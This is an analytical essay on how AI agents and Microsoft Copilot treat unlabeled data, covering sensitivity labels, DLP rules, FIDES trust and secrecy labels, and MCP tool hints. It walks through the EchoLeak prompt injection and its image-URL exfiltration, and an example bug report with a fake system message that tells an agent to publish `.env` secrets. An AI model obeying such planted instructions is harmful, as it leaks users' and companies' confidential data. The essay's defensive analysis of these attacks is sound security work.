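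The server labels the scanner's traffic by its address, so it applies the same trusted label even if an attacker takes over the scanner or sends traffic that appears to come from it. For agents, a fallback label by source would work well for a payroll system that only a few people can write to, but badly for a shared mailbox, where messages written by different people have the same address and would get the same label.

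### When a missing label is informative

The different rules for files and packets make sense given how much legitimate material arrives without a label in each case. Suppose a server receives 10,000 connections a day, all unlabeled, and ten are hostile. Each connection then has a 0.1% chance of being hostile. In the earlier example, where a wrong permission caused 1,000 units of harm and a needless block caused 5, blocking was worthwhile only above about 0.5%. The server should therefore accept unlabeled connections, since refusing them would block 9,990 legitimate connections to stop ten attacks.

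Now suppose 99% of the legitimate computers start sending labels, which the attackers cannot do. About 100 legitimate connections a day still lack labels, as do the ten hostile ones. The chance that an unlabeled connection is hostile rises to 10/110, or about 9%, so the server should refuse it, even though the number of attacks and the harm each would do have not changed. With these numbers, strict becomes the better default once about 80% of legitimate connections have labels.

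The result depends on attackers being unable to obtain labels. If they can forge labels or take over a computer that sends them, treating unlabeled traffic strictly stops fewer attacks but still hinders legitimate visitors without labels.

SELinux's strict rule for files needs a slightly different justification, because most unlabeled files are not hostile. They come from an old disk or from a week when SELinux was off. The rule is practical because files are easy to label and keep their labels afterwards. If an administrator adds a disk with 50,000 unlabeled files, one command labels them all. Unlabeled packets have no lasting fix like this, because new ones arrive every second.

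An agent reads both kinds of material. A company's document library is like the disk, since someone could label it in bulk and then apply a strict default to the few documents left over. Email from outside is like network traffic, because new messages will keep arriving unlabeled even if the company labels all the old ones. A strict secrecy default would therefore restrict incoming mail indefinitely, so a fallback label for each source is more practical.

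But bulk labeling is harder for documents than for Linux files. SELinux can relabel a disk quickly because its developers have listed what belongs where and most system files stay where the installer put them. A company can reasonably assume that its payroll folder contains payroll records, but many of its documents are in places more like `/tmp`, such as download folders and shared drives where people have saved whatever they were working on. To label those, someone has to look at the documents themselves.

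## Microsoft 365 Copilot: unlabeled documents are readable unless something else stops it

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions and drafts text using an organization's email and files. Most of the files are in SharePoint, which hosts shared sites, or OneDrive, which stores each employee's own files. Unless an administrator restricts it, Copilot can use any unlabeled document that the user has permission to open.

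### Permissions first, labels second

Copilot handles each request with the user's permissions, so it can't draw on a file the user can't open. Administrators can also use Purview, Microsoft's set of data security tools, to add data-loss-prevention (DLP) rules that exclude items with particular sensitivity labels. In an example from Microsoft, a company labels its data Public, Internal, Confidential, Highly Confidential or Personal, and excludes the last two. Copilot then doesn't read those items, but it may still list them as sources beneath an answer, and a file name alone can reveal sensitive information.

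As of April 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed three conditions for Purview DLP rules for Copilot. One matched chosen labels on files and emails. The other two looked for sensitive information, such as a passport number, in the text a user typed. No condition could match stored files based on a missing label, so the rules didn't block unlabeled files. In October, *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) still warned that a rule has nothing to match in an unlabeled library, and that no rule can serve as a catch-all for unlabeled files.

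This default is looser than "this user only" but much stricter than "public". A SharePoint file without a sensitivity label still has a list of people who may open it. For many documents, that list is the best evidence of who should see them. Like any access control, though, it doesn't apply to text that someone copies out of the file.

The access lists are also often too long. Microsoft calls this oversharing and says it is generally accidental. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, mentions sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Before Copilot, an employee who wanted to find a badly protected salary file had to know where to look and spend time searching. Copilot removes most of that effort without changing anyone's permissions.

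Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. Zenity sells software for controlling agents and Bargury gave no count, so his remark shows that the problem occurs but not how often. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering".

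### When Copilot couldn't find the label

Copilot could also read some labeled content because the rules could not check its label. As of April 2026, the rules covered emails sent since January 1, 2025 and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, but not calendar invitations or the contents of files that users uploaded into a prompt.

According to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), the storage limit existed because the service that checked labels looked them up using the file's SharePoint or OneDrive address. A spreadsheet on a laptop's own disk has no such address, so it could be labeled Highly Confidential and still count as unlabeled when its owner opened it and asked Copilot about it.

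A strict default would have blocked that spreadsheet, along with every other file on the laptop. Microsoft instead changed the Office programs to read the label from the open file and pass it on, with rollout planned to start in mid-April 2026. This was the better fix because the labels existed and only the lookup was missing. An agent's designer should rule out the same fault before deciding how to treat content that appears to have no label.

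Encryption can stop Copilot from reading an unlabeled file where a rule cannot. Bertram explains that Copilot needs the rights to view an encrypted file and extract text from it to work with that file. An owner who withholds the extraction right keeps the contents from Copilot everywhere, but also prevents people from copying text out of the file. Bertram recommends this for a few files that no machine should ever read.

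The label-based rule also requires Microsoft's more expensive E5 plan or an add-on. A company with Copilot on the cheaper E3 plan, without the add-on, can label every document and still have no DLP rule that acts on those labels.

### Detecting sensitive content without a label

Microsoft plans to close part of the gap in January 2027 with a preview that will let administrators stop Copilot from using files that contain sensitive data, even if the files have no label. The preview will also cover files that users attach or link to in a prompt. Microsoft's *information protection and governance* page describes the change, which the company announced at its Ignite conference in November 2026. In Microsoft's example, an employee links to an unlabeled financial plan, Purview finds a bank routing number in it, and Copilot is blocked from using the file.

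A similar control is due for Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer tasks. Microsoft (2026) had already planned to extend the label-based rules to Cowork that October. On December 3, Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reported that the control would keep "pre-classified" sensitive files and emails out of Cowork's answers, with both the preview and the full release estimated for January.

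Neither control blocks a file just because it has no label. Purview must first detect something in the content, so an unlabeled file stays available if Purview finds nothing. This is the option of inferring a label from content, with a permissive default.

Sensitive files can get past it in two ways. First, Purview may never have examined the file. Microsoft acknowledges that protection policies "have nothing to act on" when nobody has opened an old file for years and Purview hasn't classified it. A repeat scan of old files, also due for preview in January, should reduce this problem. Second, the file may not contain a recognizable pattern, such as a card number. A plan to close the Leeds office, for example, is ordinary prose. A company can add its own patterns, such as a project's code name, but it has to think of them in advance.

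The new control still makes complete labeling less important, as Albert Hoitingh notes in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Information security and compliance, 2026). Hoitingh also warns that Microsoft's improved detectors will change which files match existing policies, and advises companies to test for unexpected blocks and gaps.

Detecting sensitive files can be better than blocking everything unlabeled. Suppose a company has 60,000 unlabeled files, of which 1,200 are sensitive, and 120 of those sensitive files are open to employees who shouldn't see them. Purview recognizes three-quarters of the sensitive files and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each file comes up in one Copilot answer, and each of the 120 overshared files comes up in an answer to someone who shouldn't see it. As before, a leak counts as 1,000 units of harm and a needless block as 5.

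| Rule for unlabeled files | Leaks | Needless blocks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot may use them all | 120 | 0 | 120,000 |
| Copilot may use none of them | 0 | 59,880 | 299,400 |
| Copilot may use those in which Purview finds nothing | 30 | 1,398 | 36,990 |

The strict rule stops every leak but costs the most, because so few of the unlabeled files are both sensitive and overshared. Detection would still cost less than the permissive rule if Purview recognized only a quarter of the sensitive files. Correcting permissions could be more effective than either. If the company cut the overshared files from 120 to 12, letting Copilot use everything would cost only 12,000, plus the work of reviewing the permissions.

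Microsoft will also apply content checks to some agents that run on employees' Windows computers, including the coding assistant Claude Code. If one of these agents tries to send a password or access key to an outside service, a DLP rule will be able to block the tool call. Source code rarely has a sensitivity label, so checking what leaves the computer is more useful to developers than stopping agents from reading unlabeled files.

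### A default label for new files

Microsoft also tries to reduce the number of unlabeled documents. Its *Start with default labeling*, part of a guide to making files "secure by default", recommends that every new or updated document get the label Confidential\All Employees unless someone chooses another. The label can encrypt the file so that only people in the organization can open it, and DLP rules block sharing with outsiders.

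Emails default to a milder label, General, which permits sharing with outside partners. Microsoft says this reduces friction and lets people work normally. A strict default would interrupt employees each time they emailed a customer, whereas most documents stay inside the company. The guide also recommends a setting that gives an email the label of any confidential file attached to it, so that emailing a file doesn't bypass the stricter default.

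The guide has procedures for people whom the default gets in the way of:

- An employee who wants to send one document outside reviews it, decides that it isn't confidential and changes the label to General.
- An employee who shares many files with a partner labels the whole SharePoint site General. If someone adds a Confidential file, it stays protected and the employee gets a notification.
- An employee whose Excel add-in can't handle encrypted files switches to a label called Internal exception, which removes the encryption but still blocks outside sharing.

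Lowering a label requires a justification, but what counts as lowering depends on how an administrator ranks the labels. If Internal exception ranks above Confidential\All Employees, switching to it counts as raising the label, and the employee can remove the encryption without explaining why.

This default changes little for Copilot. Every employee has full permissions under Confidential\All Employees, so Copilot can still use the file to answer any employee who can open it. The label mainly prevents the file from leaving the company. It resembles the British OFFICIAL level and has the same advantage that combining any number of such files doesn't raise the label.

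### Strict when a file leaves

Microsoft does recommend a strict rule for unlabeled files elsewhere. DLP has a condition called "Content is not labeled", which administrators can use for email and for employees' computers. *Address files with highest sensitivity*, the second part of Microsoft's guide, suggests using it to block uploads of unlabeled Office and PDF files to websites. Employees then have to open and label a file before uploading it.

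The same company therefore blocks unlabeled files from leaving but lets Copilot read them. That makes sense, because the person uploading a file usually knows what is in it and can label it in a few seconds. A Copilot answer may draw on a dozen files that belong to other people, and the employee asking may not know how to label them or have the right to do so.

The combination does not cover copied text. The upload rule acts only on files, so an employee can copy three paragraphs of a Copilot answer into an email that has the default label General. A rule that looks for card numbers might catch some of this text, but the missing label on the original file will not stop the email.

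### Labeling the old files

Microsoft introduced default labels for SharePoint libraries (folders of documents on a site) in 2022, but at first they applied only to new and modified files. A contract from 2019 that nobody had edited since stayed unlabeled, and Copilot could use it.

*Secure data as AI scales* (Bothra, 2026) announced in March 2026 that Purview could extend a library's default label to the files already in it, so that companies could protect them before Copilot read them. *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest* (Redmond, 2026) called this a good idea with one weakness. As of early November, each organization could have only one such policy, which could process only ten sites, so a company with 2,000 sites could cover 0.5% of them.

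Other automatic labeling policies can cover many more files because they apply a label according to a file's content or type instead of its library's default. At Ignite, Microsoft raised the limit for these policies from 100,000 to 500,000 files a day and allowed a single policy to cover every site that matches a rule, such as having "Finance" in the address. At the new limit, a company could label ten million old files in 20 days instead of 100.

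Microsoft's guide uses a policy of this kind to put Confidential\All Employees on every Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF file in the chosen sites. This is about as quick and mechanical as relabeling a Linux disk. It works because nearly any internal document could have that label, but the same method couldn't find the few files that only the board should read.

It is hard to say how much work remains, because many published estimates of how many files lack labels come from companies that sell labeling or security software and have a reason to make the problem look large. A company can get a better figure for its own files by running a labeling policy in simulation, which now previews up to 20 million matching files without changing any.

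### When every file is Confidential

Some people who manage these systems object to default labels. Åsne Holtklimpen writes in *You labelled your data. Now prove it means something* (Agder in the cloud, 2026) that merely mentioning them started an argument. The obvious objection is that a label applied to every file doesn't distinguish one from another. If 97 of a company's 100 documents are Confidential\All Employees, the label doesn't help anyone find the two that contain salaries.

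The objection matters for Copilot because its rules work by label. If an administrator excludes Confidential\All Employees, Copilot loses nearly everything it could use. Otherwise, the salary files stay as available as they were without a label. Someone or something still has to find the sensitive files and give them a higher label. In Microsoft's guide, automatic detection does much of this work, starting with passwords and other credentials.

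Defenders of the default can reply that a label also determines how the company treats a file, so it can protect the file even if it describes the contents inaccurately. An employee can send an unlabeled salary file to an outside address freely, but if the file has the default label, they have to change the label first. That gives them an occasion to look at the contents and leaves a record if something goes wrong.

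This reply holds only if the label triggers some protection. Holtklimpen advises testing this by taking a document labeled Confidential and trying to share it outside the company, open it as the recipient, or ask Copilot about it. If a company applied the label but never turned on the encryption or the DLP rules, the label would only add a footer to each page.

Making Confidential the default also makes exceptions more informative, at least at first, because a document marked General is one that somebody decided to open up. That stops being true once people change the label out of habit, much as routine overclassification makes a government stamp less meaningful. Recording whether a person or the system chose each label would help, because otherwise a Confidential label could mean either that someone judged the document confidential or that nobody has looked at it.

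### Labels on what Copilot writes

Copilot also creates documents, which need labels too. Since a release on July 1, 2026, files that Copilot generates get the highest sensitivity label found in the data it used. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) tested this with invented documents about a company takeover. Kusenberg asked Copilot to turn a conversation based on Highly Confidential material into a Word report, and the report was labeled Highly Confidential although nobody had set the label manually.

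Copilot in Word had already been passing on the label of a source document since early 2024, and PowerPoint and Outlook do so as well. Before July 2026, files that Copilot generated outside those programs did not automatically inherit a label. If Copilot can't apply the label now, it notifies the user, who should resolve the problem before storing or sharing the file. The label that Word displays is the proof of a document's classification. Kusenberg points out that a sentence from Copilot about the classification proves nothing, because a model wrote it.

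Kusenberg describes this as classification by provenance, because Copilot doesn't judge whether the new text is sensitive. This approach is therefore vulnerable to the usual label creep.

Giving a document the highest label among its sources is simpler than intersecting their reader lists, but it can let too many people read the result. Suppose a company has one label for its finance team and another for its lawyers, and ranks the lawyers' label higher. A report drawn from both kinds of file gets the lawyers' label, so lawyers who can't open the finance files can read figures taken from them. Intersecting the lists would limit the report to people on both teams.

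Unlabeled sources don't affect the label a new document inherits. If Copilot writes a report from nine unlabeled files and one labeled General, the report inherits General. If all ten are unlabeled, the report gets the company's default label for new documents, if it has set one. A missing label therefore counts as the lowest one, and when Copilot copies figures from an unlabeled salary file into a report, the file's permission list doesn't protect the copied figures. This is a stronger argument for default labels than their effect when Copilot reads a file.

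### A temporary list of approved sites

Companies that wanted to use Copilot before cleaning up their permissions needed something faster than labeling. In 2024 Microsoft added Restricted SharePoint Search, which limited company-wide search and Copilot to a list of up to 100 sites that an administrator had approved.

This is a strict default for whole sites. A site that nobody had reviewed was off the list, regardless of its files' contents or labels. The administrator listed only approved sites, as in positive tainting, and so made at most 100 decisions instead of one for each file.

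The list had deliberate exceptions. Copilot could still use an employee's own files, files that colleagues had shared with them directly and files they had recently opened, so an overshared document that someone had already found remained available. The feature also did not change the underlying permissions, so an employee with a link could still open a file on an unapproved site. Microsoft presented it as a short-term measure to give companies time to review their sites, and did not treat it as a security boundary.

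It would work poorly as a permanent arrangement for a company with thousands of sites, because Copilot would miss most of what employees need. As a first step, it has an advantage over a strict default for unlabeled files. An administrator can give Copilot access to the payroll handbook and product manuals on the first day, without waiting for anyone to label them.

### Two failures

In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat had summarized emails labeled confidential, even though companies had DLP rules to prevent it. According to John, a code error affected messages in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Microsoft said it had addressed the problem. The scope was fairly narrow, since the summaries went to people who could already open those messages, but the one control that companies had set up specifically to keep Copilot away from such text still failed.

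A stricter default for unlabeled content would probably not have helped, because the emails had labels. It would have blocked the summaries only if the error hid those labels from the check, as happened with files on local disks. If the software skipped the check altogether, no default would have helped. Microsoft's description of a code error fits either case.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on Copilot. John recalls that researchers called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, because the victim didn't have to open or click anything. The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions, worded as if for a human reader so that Microsoft's injection filter would miss them. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Following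 the instructions, it put the most sensitive text it had into the web address of an image. The employee's browser sent that text to the attacker when it tried to load the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

A strict secrecy default would have reduced what the attacker could steal but would not have stopped the attack. Copilot would still have had access to the employee's email, the conversation and the labeled files it was allowed to use, even with every unlabeled file excluded.

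A strict trust default could have stopped the leak by treating the outside email as untrusted and blocking outgoing requests from any context that contained both untrusted and private material. This would have worked only if the system counted loading an image as an outgoing request. A designer who assumed that data could leave only through sent emails and shared files would have checked those and missed the image.

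Copilot could have identified the email as external without a label from the sender, because mail systems already record that information. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* describes a later option that uses it to keep emails from external senders out of the material Copilot draws on, with a rollout from June to August 2026. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, confirmed in late August that the option was in preview and off by default.

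Turning the option on would have kept the EchoLeak email out of Copilot's context. It would also stop Copilot from summarizing a customer's complaint for a support worker, even though the summary is harmless if only the worker sees it. The option restricts what Copilot may read because Copilot has no setting that lets it read an outside email and then limits what it can do afterwards.

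## Microsoft's FIDES: unlabeled tool results are untrusted but public

FIDES is a security layer that can let an agent read an outside email and then limit the agent's actions, which Copilot has no way to do. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the design in 2025. In May 2026, Microsoft released an experimental version in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. That version treats an unlabeled tool result as untrusted, the strictest trust setting, but public, the loosest secrecy setting.

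### Hiding text from the model

An agent that only tracked labels would soon get stuck, because one external email would make its whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this where it can by storing the email outside the model's context.

When a tool returns something that would raise the context label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a later request, and FIDES fills in the text just before the tool runs. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The model requests the emails and gets back the name `#read_emails_0`. It then requests a Slack message to the colleague with `#read_emails_0` as the body. An instruction hidden in one of the emails can't change the recipient, because the model has never seen the emails.

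A policy for the Slack tool can therefore require a trusted source for the recipient and accept any text in the body. FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the model, so it doesn't need to trace individual characters as WASP does.

FIDES can also hide part of a result. If a calendar tool labels event times trusted and descriptions untrusted, the model sees the times and a variable name in place of each description.

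FIDES summarizes hidden text with a quarantined model, a second language model that has no tools and can't see the rest of the conversation. Costa and colleagues took this idea from the programmer Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern. If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may repeat it in the summary but can't carry it out. The summary is stored in a new variable and stays untrusted. An attacker can still mislead the user by making the summary false.

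Some tasks depend on the hidden text. An agent told to complete today's tasks in a to-do app has to know what they are. It can open the variable, which raises the context label, or ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. The paper's version records the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email but reject free text.

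A single yes-or-no answer can carry only a little of an instruction or a secret, but many answers together can carry much more. Fourteen answers distinguish 2^14 = 16,384 possibilities, enough to reveal a four-digit PIN. Under the paper's rule for combining labels, fourteen yes-or-no answers still have the type "yes or no", so the label doesn't show how much information has accumulated.

The labels also miss implicit flows. If an agent reads a secret and then searches the web for hotels in Oslo instead of Rome, someone who sees the search may learn something about the secret, even though the agent copied none of it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap, as TaintDroid's designers did. Closing it would essentially mean banning every tool call with publicly visible effects after an agent reads anything secret.

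The Agent Framework version is simpler in two ways. It replaces reader lists with three secrecy levels: public, private and `user_identity`, which is for passwords, personal data and similar material. Two customers' records get the same label, so a tool cleared for `user_identity` could send one customer's details to the other. It also hides text automatically only if the text is untrusted, so the main model receives private text directly when the source is trusted.

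### A bug report with a hidden instruction

Microsoft's documentation illustrates FIDES with an agent that handles GitHub bug reports. The agent can read issues, read and write files in the repository, and post public comments. An attacker submits a believable report about a failed build on a Mac and adds a paragraph disguised as a system message. In it, the attacker claims that a maintainer has approved access to the project's secrets and tells the agent to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and post the contents as a reply.

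The programmer has labeled issues as untrusted, and as public if the repository is public. Repository files are private. The tool for posting comments, `post_comment`, accepts only public data, and `write_file` cannot run in an untrusted context. The example has hiding turned off, so the model reads the whole report and may follow the instruction.

| Request | Label of the result | Context label afterwards | Outcome |
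|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Runs |
| Read `.env` | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Runs |
| Post the contents | No result | Untrusted, private | Stopped, because the tool's limit is public |

If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a file instead, the untrusted context would have stopped `write_file`.

FIDES lets the agent read the passwords and blocks only the step that would publish them. The agent then can't post even a harmless reply to anyone else in the same run, so the attacker can still disrupt its work without stealing the file. Starting a new run for each issue would limit the damage to the attacker's own report.

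When FIDES blocks a call, it can either return an error or ask a person to approve the call, depending on how the programmer configures it. In the example, FIDES asks for approval, so a maintainer who approves the request without reading it would still publish the passwords.

The example also shows how much a single untrusted item can restrict an agent. The agent has `write_file` to fix obvious typos, but it will usually have read an issue first, so almost every fix needs approval. Microsoft acknowledges that after one such issue, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. It is considering labels that apply to single messages, or that weaken when the framework condenses an old conversation. Weakening labels this way would need care, because a condensed malicious email may still contain the malicious instruction.

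Microsoft lists other limitations. Approval requests name the tool and the label that blocked it but explain little else. The quarantined model can answer only one request at a time, with no follow-up conversation.

### What the defaults cover

The programmer in this example labeled every source. When a programmer leaves a label out, FIDES treats ordinary content, such as the developer's instructions to the agent, as trusted and public, and tool results as untrusted and public.

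The same text can therefore get different labels depending on how it arrives. In Agent Framework, components called context providers add text to a conversation. If one adds saved notes without a label, the rule for ordinary content makes the notes trusted, even if they quote an email from a stranger. Microsoft also warns in its safety guidance that a compromised storage system could change the roles recorded for messages in saved conversations, giving those messages more trust. An attacker might, for example, make a tool's output look like a message from the user.

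Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the post that announced the release, gave a looser default for unlabeled tool results, treating them as trusted and public. The developers asked whether an untrusted default would suit people's agents. The documentation repeats much of the post but gives the stricter, untrusted default, so Microsoft probably changed the setting later, though the post may have been wrong. A programmer can avoid the uncertainty by setting both defaults explicitly.

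Microsoft writes that, under the stricter default, a tool that a programmer forgot to label "fails closed rather than open", but this is true only for trust. Secrecy fails open, because unlabeled results get the loosest secrecy label, public.

### A payroll tool that nobody labeled

Suppose a company gives the bug-report agent a new tool, `read_payroll`, without labeling it. An employee asks the agent to check whether a contractor, Dana, has been paid, and to post the answer on public issue 42. The model reads the payroll and writes that Dana's payment went out on Friday, then adds what two other contractors earned. Nobody has attacked the agent, but Costa and colleagues point out that models can make harmful mistakes even when all their data is trusted.

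FIDES's confidentiality check doesn't block the comment, because the payroll data counts as public by default and `post_comment` accepts public data. The same check kept the passwords in `.env` from leaking, but it fails here because the payroll data has the wrong label.

The untrusted mark could stop the comment if the programmer barred `post_comment` from running in untrusted contexts. But this agent mainly replies to public issues, which are all untrusted. With hiding off, such a rule would require approval for every reply to an issue the agent had read. The programmer therefore has a good reason not to apply the rule to `post_comment`, even though it is the tool most likely to leak the payroll.

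Hiding, which is on by default, offers some accidental protection. The payroll result is untrusted, so FIDES puts it in a variable, and the main model can't repeat earnings that aren't in its context. But to find out whether Dana has been paid, the agent has to open the variable or have the quarantined model read it. If the agent opens the variable, the payroll data enters the context and still counts as public.

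Setting only the trust label can make matters worse. A programmer who knows that the payroll comes from a well-kept internal database might mark the tool's results as trusted but leave their secrecy label at its default, public. The trust label would be accurate, but it would remove the only restriction on the data. FIDES would no longer hide the payroll, and every tool would accept it.

### Undeclared tools

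Whether the untrusted mark protects the payroll also depends on two points that Microsoft's documentation leaves unclear. One is how FIDES labels the result of a tool with no declared label. According to the list of settings, the result gets the default label, but according to the explanation of how labels spread, it gets the join of the labels on the tool's inputs. Both could be correct if the default applies only when no inputs are labeled, but the documentation doesn't specify this.

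If an undeclared tool fetches a web page from an address the user typed, the default labels the page untrusted. The join would label it trusted because the user's message is trusted, and an attacker's page could then steer the agent.

Using the default alone would cause a different problem, because an undeclared translation tool could take a private document and return a translation labeled public. Joining the default with the labels on the inputs would be safer, since it would make the web page untrusted and keep the translation private. The paper's formal model joins the labels of the request, its inputs and any stored data the tool reads, which is possible because the model assumes that the stored data already has labels.

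It is also unclear whether a tool runs in an untrusted context if nobody has declared what it accepts. In the bug-report example, `read_file` does run in one. `write_file` also has its own rule against untrusted contexts, which it would not need if undeclared tools were already blocked there. But Microsoft also provides a list of tools that are allowed to run in untrusted contexts, which would be unnecessary if undeclared tools could already run there.

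The worked example is probably the better guide, since it follows specific calls through a specific configuration. If the example is right, FIDES fails open for tools as well as for secrecy. If a programmer forgot to restrict a payment tool, instructions in any email the agent read could trigger it.

These are the possibilities for the payroll comment if hiding is off, the agent has read nothing else, and `post_comment` has only its secrecy limit.

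| Label on the payroll result | If such tools accept untrusted contexts | If they refuse untrusted contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted, public (the default) | Posted | Stopped |
| Trusted, public (the join of the inputs) | Posted | Posted |
| Trusted, private (set by the programmer) | Stopped | Stopped |

A developer can check which behavior applies by turning enforcement off and running a few test tasks. In this mode, FIDES still tracks labels and logs the calls it would have stopped.

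Correct labels help only if the policy uses them. Microsoft gives a sample policy for a tool that posts to Teams, its workplace chat service. The policy allows any message the agent writes in a trusted context. If the context is untrusted, it checks whether the channel's members are allowed to read the content. This stops attackers from triggering leaks, but it assumes that disclosures from a trusted context are intentional. The policy would therefore let the model disclose the other contractors' earnings by mistake, because the payroll is trusted and the disclosure would be treated as the employee's choice.

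### Setting both defaults to the maximum

A company could try to prevent the payroll leak by choosing the strictest defaults. Unlabeled tool results are already untrusted, so it would only need to raise their secrecy from public to `user_identity`.

Suppose the bug-report agent also has an undeclared tool that searches the product's public manual. With the stricter default, one search raises the context to `user_identity`. The agent can still read issues and files and use any tool cleared for that level. It can't post public comments without approval, and it can't use a tool limited to private data, such as one that updates an internal wiki.

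A strict label on content has no effect unless someone has also set a secrecy limit on the tool that sends it. If a company forgot to label both its payroll and its posting tool, the tool could still leak the payroll under even the strictest default for content, provided that undeclared tools accept untrusted contexts.

Suppose an agent searches a public manual once, reads four public issues, posts four replies and fixes one typo. Hiding is off, and FIDES requests approval once for each call it stops. With the public default, it requests approval only for the typo fix, because the issues are untrusted. With the `user_identity` default, it also requests approval for the four replies, which raises the total from one to five. The four extra requests are false alarms because the manual is public.

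If undeclared tools don't accept untrusted contexts, FIDES requires five approvals under either default. The issues have already made the context untrusted, so the stricter secrecy label adds no approvals.

The number of added approvals also depends on the order of the steps. If the agent posts three of the replies before it searches the manual, the stricter default adds one approval instead of four. Microsoft suggests letting agents see the labels and policies so that they can plan around such blocks.

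Turning on hiding has the largest effect on how disruptive a stricter secrecy default would be. The stricter default wouldn't hide any more text, because FIDES already hides unlabeled tool results as untrusted. In the paper's design, hidden text leaves the context label unchanged, so only replies that used the manual would need approval. The framework's version appears to work the same way, since Microsoft says the context becomes tainted when the agent reveals hidden data. A strict secrecy default is therefore much less disruptive when the agent can do most of its work without looking at the unlabeled text.

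### Why trust and secrecy have different defaults

Microsoft calls its combination of untrusted and public "secure-by-default" but doesn't explain why the secrecy default is so permissive. Several reasons seem likely, though all are inferences.

Tool results, like unlabeled content in general, are more often untrustworthy than secret. FIDES can tell that text came from a tool, but not who is allowed to read it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that data needs a label from something that understands it. GitHub's system uses a separate component for each source, and the one for GitHub can determine, for example, how far to trust a review comment from a project collaborator.

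A strict trust default is also easier to work with than a strict secrecy default. An agent can pass untrusted text along in a variable or have the quarantined model summarize it. Agent Framework doesn't automatically hide text just because it is private, so a strict secrecy default would interrupt more tasks when the text came from a trusted source.

Microsoft may also have wanted programmers to be able to add FIDES to existing agents. Those agents start with no labels, so a strict secrecy default would block any tool limited to public data once the agent read its first tool result. Many programmers would probably turn the checks off, much as most Ruby programmers never used taint checking.

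These are reasonable grounds for not choosing the strictest secrecy label, but they don't make it safe to label payroll data public. Microsoft has suggested an intermediate rule that labels a tool's results private if the tool requires users to sign in. The payroll tool would need a sign-in and the public manual wouldn't, so this rule would stop the comment about earnings and still allow replies based on the manual. But if a public bug tracker required an account, the rule would wrongly label its issues private and stop the agent from replying to them.

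## The Model Context Protocol: undescribed tools are presumed risky

A programmer who builds an agent with FIDES chooses its tools and can label each one. Many agents also use tools written by strangers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that AAIF's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) describes as a practical way to connect AI applications to tools, data and services. A server is a program that offers tools, such as GitHub search. A client, such as Claude Desktop, is the program on the agent's side that connects to the server. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a Brown University master's thesis, cites a directory that listed more than 16,000 servers by July 2025.

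### Four hints and their defaults

The current version of the Model Context Protocol came out on July 28, 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool to describe its risks, and the specification gives a default for each hint the server leaves out.

| Hint | What "yes" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify anything | No |
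| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | Yes |

A client that follows these defaults assumes that an undescribed tool might delete files and might return text from an attacker.

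Most of the hints help a client decide whether to ask the user before a call. The open-world hint also matters after the call, because it concerns what the result may contain. In March 2026 the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), advised treating anything that counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content. It added that "external" can mean outside the company's network or outside the user's computer, depending on where the server runs.

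No hint indicates whether a tool's data is secret, so a payroll tool and a weather tool can have identical hints. Servers can also state an "audience" for a piece of content, but this only distinguishes the user from the AI assistant and doesn't list who may read the content.

### Hints from untrusted servers

Under the specification, clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers. A malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. When the protocol's developers first discussed hints, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another developer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The developers compromised by calling all the flags hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

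A client can safely ignore a tool's hints because each default is already the most cautious value, and a hint can only loosen it. If a client ignores hints from authors it doesn't know, it assumes the worst case for their tools. A dishonest author then gains nothing by lying, but an unknown honest author is treated the same way, however accurate the hints are.

Few clients seem to be this careful. Model Context Protocol reported that many servers supply no hints, that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, and that most clients treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it.

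ChatGPT's developer mode does apply one of the defaults. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, it treats any tool without the read-only hint as able to make changes, and such tools need the user's confirmation by default. In *Quick Fix*, Taylor describes writing a server that fetched data from the website dev.to. ChatGPT listed all of the server's tools as write tools until Taylor added the missing hints.

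Saltzer and Schroeder expected a strict default to produce this kind of mistake, which is easy to see and correct. But Taylor could correct it only because the server was Taylor's. Someone using another person's server has to keep confirming calls or turn the confirmations off.

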